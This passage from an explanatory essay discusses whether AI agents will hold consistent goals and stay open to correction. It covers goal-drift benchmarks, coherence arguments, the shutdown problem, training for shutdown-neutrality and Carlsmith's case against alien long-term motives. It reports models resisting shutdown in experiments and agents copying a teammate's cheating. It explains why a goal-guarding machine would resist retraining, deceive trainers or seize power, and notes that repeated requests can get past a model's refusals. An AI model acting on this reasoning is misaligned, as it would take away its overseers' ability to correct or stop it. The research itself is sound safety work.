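Simulated businesses test more directly whether an agent can stick to a course of action. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a vending machine business over more than 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These collapses were not clearly linked to the model's context window filling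 up, so running out of memory does not seem to explain them. The same model with the same aim could do well in one run and fail completely in another, much as the hot mess theory would predict.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to exploit the agent. The headline score averages five runs, so it can hide a meltdown in one of them. Four runs ending with $5,000 and one ending with nothing have the same average as five runs ending with $4,000.

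In *MerchantBench*, eight language models ran an online shop through 48 simulated years in total. The best combination of model and software ended with 27.3 per cent of the human participants' average net assets. The agents had to keep track of individual orders and revisit earlier decisions when results came in late. An agent that does this badly will lose money even if it consistently aims at profit, so a low score does not show that it abandoned the goal.

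### Goal drift

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from the objective it was given. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that drift is hard to detect because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) measured it by having models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions told the models to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed them to reduce emissions. The two aims called for different stocks. If a model invested its whole budget, its drift score was the share it had put into stocks that didn't serve the profit goal.

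The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal, but the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with its earlier decisions still in view. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A model's steadiness therefore depended partly on the earlier behaviour it could see, as it did for the agents that copied a teammate's cheating.

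Some models identified the goal but did not fully act on it. In another test, agents had to reduce emissions for a time and then switch to pursuing profit. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch was due, most identified profit as the current goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they did not sell the green stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, because the instructions told agents to use the whole budget and the same models had done so in other tests. It could also be a failure to work out everything the goal required. In a related test, making that requirement explicit was enough to keep GPT-5-mini pursuing its goal.

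An agent can also depart from its instructions because it has a consistent preference of its own. In a second simulation, a hospital told the agent to put insured patients first, while messages from the administration and the deaths of critically ill patients pressed it to treat the sickest first. An agent that treated the sickest first at every step would score as having drifted badly, even though its priority never changed.

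The most informative test for step 5 changed the goal partway through. After each model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in most runs. In the last ten steps, models nearly always followed one goal or the other almost perfectly. The models that switched were pursuing a goal consistently, but their users could replace it by editing a sentence. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing profit. They may not have registered the new instructions, or may have been continuing the pattern of their earlier trades, so even their persistence is weak evidence that they valued profit for its own sake.

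## Whether consistent goals would be good and open to correction

Suppose capable machines do become consistent, as step 5 of the argument predicts. Whether this would be good for people depends on which goals the machines end up with and whether anyone could still change those goals.

### Strange aims and cruel ones

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a mildly painful one next Wednesday. No false belief explains this, and when Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought such a preference was irrational in itself. Bostrom replied that the man could still be superb at prediction and planning. If so, an extremely intelligent machine could have equally odd goals.

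But Parfit's man is not consistent over time. Suppose the Tuesday operation involves 10 units of pain and the Wednesday one 1. On Monday he counts these as 0 and 1, so he books Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he counts them as 10 and 1, so he cancels. Steve Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) retells the philosopher Sharon Street's version, in which a woman called Hortense books surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will try to escape when the day comes, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the appointment. She also has to plan for the fact that on Tuesday she will remember every detail of the plan.

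Street also described a creature that could consistently be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Its mind changes every seven days, so that on Tuesdays it feels pain but doesn't mind it. It therefore makes sense for it to book painful operations for Tuesdays. Petersen points out that the creature then has the ordinary aim of avoiding distress.

Consistency may not rule out cruelty. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has defended the view that anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting is committed to morality. Allan Gibbard objected in 1999 that there could be a thoroughly consistent Caligula who tried to cause as much suffering as possible. His plans would not conflict with one another, and he would have no reason of his own to reform. A tyrant who sometimes spares victims on a whim might stop sparing them if he became more consistent.

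### Whether a machine could reason its way to ethics

Petersen (not the Sami Petersen who wrote about incomplete preferences) still thinks that a machine might become ethical by making its goals consistent. His argument starts from how hard it is to state a goal completely. "Make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a clip counts if nobody is left with paper to clip. Programmers can't settle every question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

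Petersen suggests that a machine could learn a final goal by using consistency as its standard, because consistency is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. This is meant to answer the objection that any standard the machine used to correct its goal would seem to have been its real goal all along, while a change made without a standard would be arbitrary. People seem to learn goals in a similar way when they work out what they want from life. They start with a vague aim, such as happiness, and fill in the details to fit their beliefs and their other aims.

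Petersen also argues that a machine's plans have to fit those of its future selves, or it will work against itself, as Hortense does. But people can copy and rewrite software, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate descendant that carries on the same project. He reasons that if the machine sees its successors as carrying on its goals, it should also see itself as carrying on the goals of its designers, who were carrying on the goals of others. It would have to reconcile all these goals to work out its own, and Petersen thinks this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

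He puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. His summary of the argument has six steps. If the steps were independent and equally likely, he would be about 82 per cent sure of each.

The argument looks weaker when it is extended from a machine's successors to its designers. A machine has a practical reason to care what its successors want, because they will affect whether it achieves its goal, but it has no similar reason to adopt its designers' goals. Many people know which career their parents intended for them and choose another without being inconsistent. The machine would have to consult its designers if its goal were defined as whatever they meant, but designers who could specify that would already have solved much of the problem.

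A machine could also make its goals consistent by discarding some of them, as the gardening machine could have done by never planting another vegetable. A machine planning to make paperclips could give no weight to human wishes that conflicted with those plans.

Petersen admits that his argument doesn't cover machines with simple goals. If programmers could specify the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip precisely enough, the machine would have nothing to learn. Language models fit his premises better, because nobody writes out their goals. But their training doesn't require them to reason about how those goals fit together.

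### Making human values consistent

Designers could instead try to give a machine a consistent version of human values. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that the machine should work out what that version would be. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but not get him the diamond. If Fred knew better, he would choose box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* is roughly what people would agree they wanted if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together.

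This method can settle some conflicts within a person. Suppose Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. The method doesn't settle other conflicts, such as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Yudkowsky calls this *muddle*, and he uses *spread* for cases where the extrapolation could lead to several different results. If there was too much of either, he wanted the machine to stop or ask a programmer instead of guessing.

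Spread is hard to avoid when the original preferences are inconsistent. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Reversing any one of these preferences produces a consistent ranking:

- A, B, C (reversing C over A)
- B, C, A (reversing A over B)
- C, A, B (reversing B over C).

Each ranking keeps two of the three original preferences, and each puts a different option first. The preferences give no reason to choose one ranking over another. Yudkowsky noticed a similar problem with the definition of volition. If several reasonable definitions were each used to improve themselves, they might lead to different final definitions, each acceptable by its own standard.

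Combining the values of different people adds another difficulty. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that take everyone's rankings of three or more options and produce one complete and transitive ranking for the group. He proved that no such rule can meet all these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
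- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting meets the last three conditions, but it can produce a cycle, as it did for the three company directors. Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids the problem by using the strength of preferences as well as their order, but it needs a common scale. Yudkowsky's proposal also takes strength into account, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

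In 2018 the computer scientist Peter Eckersley applied impossibility theorems of this kind to AI. He relied mainly on results in population ethics, where no ranking of possible populations satisfies all of a small set of widely shared intuitions. One such intuition is that a vast population with lives barely worth living is not better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Eckersley concluded that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a single exact objective. They could instead leave some options unranked, or spread their confidence over several rankings.

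The theorems imply a minimum amount of uncertainty. If three moral judgements form a cycle, every consistent ranking contradicts at least one of them. A machine that divides its confidence among consistent rankings must therefore give at least one of the judgements a probability of two thirds or less. If Eckersley is right, a machine that ranked every outcome would be more certain than human values justify. A preferential gap would represent those values more accurately, and the machine could treat it as a reason to ask someone.

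### Why an agent would guard its goals

Mistakes in a machine's goals would matter less if people could correct them later. Yudkowsky recalls realising early on that a machine which maximises a constant utility function, and can modify itself, will not let anyone tamper with that function. Such a machine judges every proposed change by its present goals. Suppose it expects to make 100 paperclips if engineers leave it alone, and only 5 if they retrain it to make staples. By its present goal, retraining is worse because it would mean 95 fewer paperclips. How much the retrained machine would value the staples does not affect that judgement.

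Bostrom calls the aim of keeping one's final goals unchanged *goal-content integrity*. He thinks that for software it is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a machine that can copy itself may not need any one copy to survive if others still pursue the same goals.

He also describes four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. It might do so to win trust, for example by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting others verify this. It might want to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about its goals. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might discard part of its utility function because storing that part uses more resources than it is likely to be worth.

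In all four cases, the agent's present goals favour the change, so these exceptions don't give people a general way to correct a machine. But they suggest that designers could try to make openness to correction one of the machine's goals. People sometimes welcome changes in what they value. For example, someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now.

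An agent can resist changes to its goals without having fully consistent preferences. One strong, stable preference may be enough if the agent understands that retraining would remove it. GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training may be an early example of this.

### When a machine would resist shutdown

One of the simplest corrections is to switch a machine off. In 2024 Elliott Thornley, who had disputed the money-pump argument for completeness, proved a theorem about when a machine would allow this. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out its conditions. People may press a shutdown button, and the machine can leave the button alone, try to stop them from pressing it, or try to press it itself. The theorem assumes that the machine:

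- ranks two options the same way whatever else is available
- has transitive preferences
- likes a higher chance of the better of two options at least as much as a lower one
- doesn't care about shifting probability between options it regards as equally good
- predicts its later choices and reasons backwards from them
- doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.

Under these conditions, a machine will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen while it stays on, and to cause shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards. Suppose that staying on has a utility of 10 for the machine, shutdown has a utility of 4, and people will press the button with a probability of one half. If the machine leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 7. If it could reduce the probability to one tenth, its expected utility would rise to 9.4,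 so it would interfere as long as doing so used up less than 2.4 units of utility.

A machine with no preference about when it shut down would have no reason to interfere with its shutdown. But Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, explains that such indifference is rare if the machine's preferences are complete, because any small improvement to one of two equally valued futures makes the machine prefer that one. To keep the machine indifferent, designers would have to keep the futures equally valuable to it whatever happened.

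Some proposals accept complete preferences and try to solve the shutdown problem in other ways. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, mention adding a correcting term to the utility function that varies to keep the expected utilities of shutting down and staying on equal. Another idea is to make shutdown the machine's goal and useful work the means of achieving it, although such a machine might misbehave to get itself switched off sooner.

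Thorstad mainly objects that the theorem describes a machine's preferences before anyone asks it to shut down. His dog would rather eat something revolting it found in the street, but drops it when he tells it to. A machine could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to shut down when asked. The request is evidence that continuing to run might be disastrous, and a machine that respected people's wishes would prefer not to defy them. Such a machine might violate the theorem's last condition, or meet it and still prefer to shut down when asked.

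This reply works for a machine that cares about people. A machine that cares only about paperclips would treat the request mainly as evidence that someone is about to press the button. Thorstad accepts that machines might lack concern for people, but he thinks anyone who predicts catastrophe has to argue separately that they will. Thornley's theorem therefore cannot replace evidence about what training makes machines care about.

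The available experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown are ambiguous. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which 13 models worked through a list of maths problems and were told partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three models completely stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply. Most of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions about whether to finish the task.

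### Training a machine to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley proposes to avoid the problem by training machines to have incomplete preferences. His machine would have preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but a preferential gap between any two in which it runs for different lengths. Unlike the gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, this one would remain however much either future was improved. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, using a model in which the machine can block or cause its own shutdown.

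Thornley defines lacking a preference between two options as choosing between them at random. He argues that a machine with no preference about how long it runs still wouldn't resist shutdown about half the time, as this definition might suggest, because real actions rarely determine exactly how long a machine will run. They only change the probabilities, and a sensible agent won't give anything up to change the probabilities of outcomes between which it has no preference. Similarly, if a shop spins a wheel to choose your free ice cream and you don't prefer any flavour, you won't bribe the assistant to bias the wheel.

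In his example, a machine that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it.

| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

A machine that maximised the expected total would resist shutdown. Thornley's machine compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases, so it allows shutdown. It behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect how long it will run. The main attraction of the proposal is that the machine is safe in this example even though it has the wrong goal.

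To train such machines, developers can reward them for varying how long they run. Cullen and colleagues describe a reward for agents that collect coins in a small grid, where pressing a button delays shutdown. An agent repeats the same grid many times, and in round *i* a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *a* is how often the agent has already chosen that length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, *m* is the most it could collect in that time, and λ is a number below 1, such as 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. In the third round, the best coin is worth 0.9 if the agent chooses the long one again and about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it cannot deliberately alternate. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much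 as it can in that time.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues introduced this method and tested it on simple agents. Cullen and colleagues then used it to train neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. Depending on the training algorithm, these agents collected an 11 or 18 per cent larger share of the coins available in the time they chose than conventionally trained agents did. This may be because random choices kept them from memorising the training grids.

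*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later account of the work, reports tests on two small language models. Researchers trained the models to choose between definite outcomes, then gave them unfamiliar questions in which they could make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so always raised the expected score but lowered the score for each possible shutdown time, as resisting did in the paperclip example.

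| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% and 30% | 59% and 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% and 23% | 53% and 0% |

The training clearly carried over to a new kind of choice, but a model that answered according to these probabilities would still pay in about a quarter of cases. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when this would have raised its score for every length. It may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general, which is safer in some situations but less useful. All these models are small, and the questions only described shutdown.

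Thorstad thinks the method would reduce performance too much. If pressing the button gave an agent time to collect a thousand coins instead of one, the trained agent would still press it only half the time. The measure of success doesn't capture this loss, because it compares an agent's coins only with the most it could have collected in the time it chose. Thorstad likens the agent to someone who refuses to pay tax, reasoning that they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail. Thornley answers that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers staying out of jail, and his machine has no preference for running longer. The machine is therefore not inconsistent, but its owner may still lose coins. The same lack of preference could stop a robot from doing maintenance whose only benefit was to keep it running.

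The proposal also doesn't rule out every form of resistance. The proof applies only when resisting has some downside for the machine, so a machine might resist when there is none. It might also create other machines that were not neutral, if this helped it regardless of its own lifespan. *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes this, but argues that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the original would face its own alignment problem if it trained a different kind of machine. A neutral machine would also not sacrifice anything to hide such a project in order to delay its shutdown, so people would be more likely to notice it.

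### Erratic machines and single-minded ones

A machine without consistent goals can be dangerous even if it never resists correction. Its errors may vary from one attempt to the next, so a test can miss them, and people can exploit them by repeating a request. If a model refuses a harmful request 99 per cent of the time, and its answers are independent, someone who asks 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting help at least once. Good behaviour can also be unstable, as it was in the agents that cheated after seeing a teammate cheat.

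On the other hand, inconsistency makes long harmful plans less likely to succeed. Suppose a plan takes 50 steps, and the machine has a 10 per cent chance of abandoning it for something else at each step. It will finish the plan only about once in 200 attempts. A machine that consistently wanted the plan to succeed would keep going and try to recover from its mistakes.

Even a modest goal could lead a consistent machine to extremes. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check that there really were 32, because each check would make success slightly more certain. A person would stop because they had other things to do. A consistent machine with many goals might stop for the same reason, so this danger comes mainly from having a single goal.

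A machine that guards its goals will protect good ones as well as bad ones. If developers could be sure of getting its goals right, they might want it to keep them, as Yudkowsky wanted in 2001. But while developers still depend on testing and retraining, an erratic machine that accepts correction is probably safer than a consistent one that resists it, as long as its mistakes are small enough for people to survive.

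### How human-like safe motives need to be

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers will get the chance to correct a very capable machine. They argue that at least one of the strange motives it acquires in training will probably be impossible to satisfy fully, so the machine could always satisfy it a little more by using more matter and energy. This is plausible for a machine that maximises a weighted sum, because once its other motives are satisfied, the insatiable one determines how it uses all its remaining resources.

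Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he replied to their book, accepts part of this. He thinks current methods may well produce alien motives, meaning ones that don't follow human concepts. A machine that maximised exactly what people call paperclips would have human-like motives in this sense. He also accepts that if a machine optimised the long-term future hard enough for slightly wrong values, the result could be worthless to people. But he doesn't think developers should build machines that people would trust to optimise the long-term future. He argues that even a machine with perfect long-term values would probably take over, because that would help it to achieve them. He would rather have machines that follow instructions and refuse to seize power.

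Such a refusal is about actions instead of outcomes. An agent that wants there to be as few lies as possible will tell one today to prevent five tomorrow, while an agent that simply won't lie will refuse, even if it expects to tell five lies later as a result. This difference matters for correction because a machine that wants its future self to be honest has a reason to deceive trainers who might change it. A machine that considers only whether its present action is honest has no such reason, but it also has no reason to protect its honesty from trainers who want to remove it, so its good behaviour depends on who controls the training.

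Carlsmith doubts that arguments for consistency rule out such machines. At each moment, the machine could rank its options consistently by a utility function that gives great weight to not lying at that moment. The function would be different a moment later, which the axioms allow. The machine might sometimes lose something by this, but the size of the loss matters. He remarks that people who want to succeed usually gain more from exercise or a public speaking class than from making their preferences fit the axioms.

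Carlsmith also argues that motives of this kind can tolerate mistakes. He imagines a machine that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The machine will still be honest wherever the two concepts match, which may include every situation that matters. An image classifier can similarly recognise cats in new photographs even if its concept of a cat differs from ours. Searching for the most cat-like image possible is riskier, because the search may find an image that fits the classifier's concept but not ours. Carlsmith thinks refusing to seize power is more like classifying photographs, while optimising the future is more like searching for the most cat-like image.

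The comparison is weaker when a machine also pursues a long-term goal, as Carlsmith expects some useful machines to do. If its owner tells it to make money without lying, it has a reason to look for harmful methods that don't count as lying. It may also lie if the gain is large enough to outweigh its aversion to lying. An absolute rule against lying could make the machine too cautious to be useful, since most actions carry some risk of breaking any given rule. A machine that already wanted power might also behave well during tests to get it later.

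Yudkowsky and Soares reply that superintelligent machines would constantly face situations unlike their training, simply because they would have more options. Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase a machine's abilities while it had no opportunity to seize power, and test it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. He says there is an argument that slightly wrong long-term goals would lead to disaster, but he has seen no similar argument about slightly wrong motives for refusing. Current models behave fairly well in new situations, which supports his view, but mainly for machines of similar ability. Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in machines more intelligent than people, and hopes that less capable AI can help researchers find a better method first.
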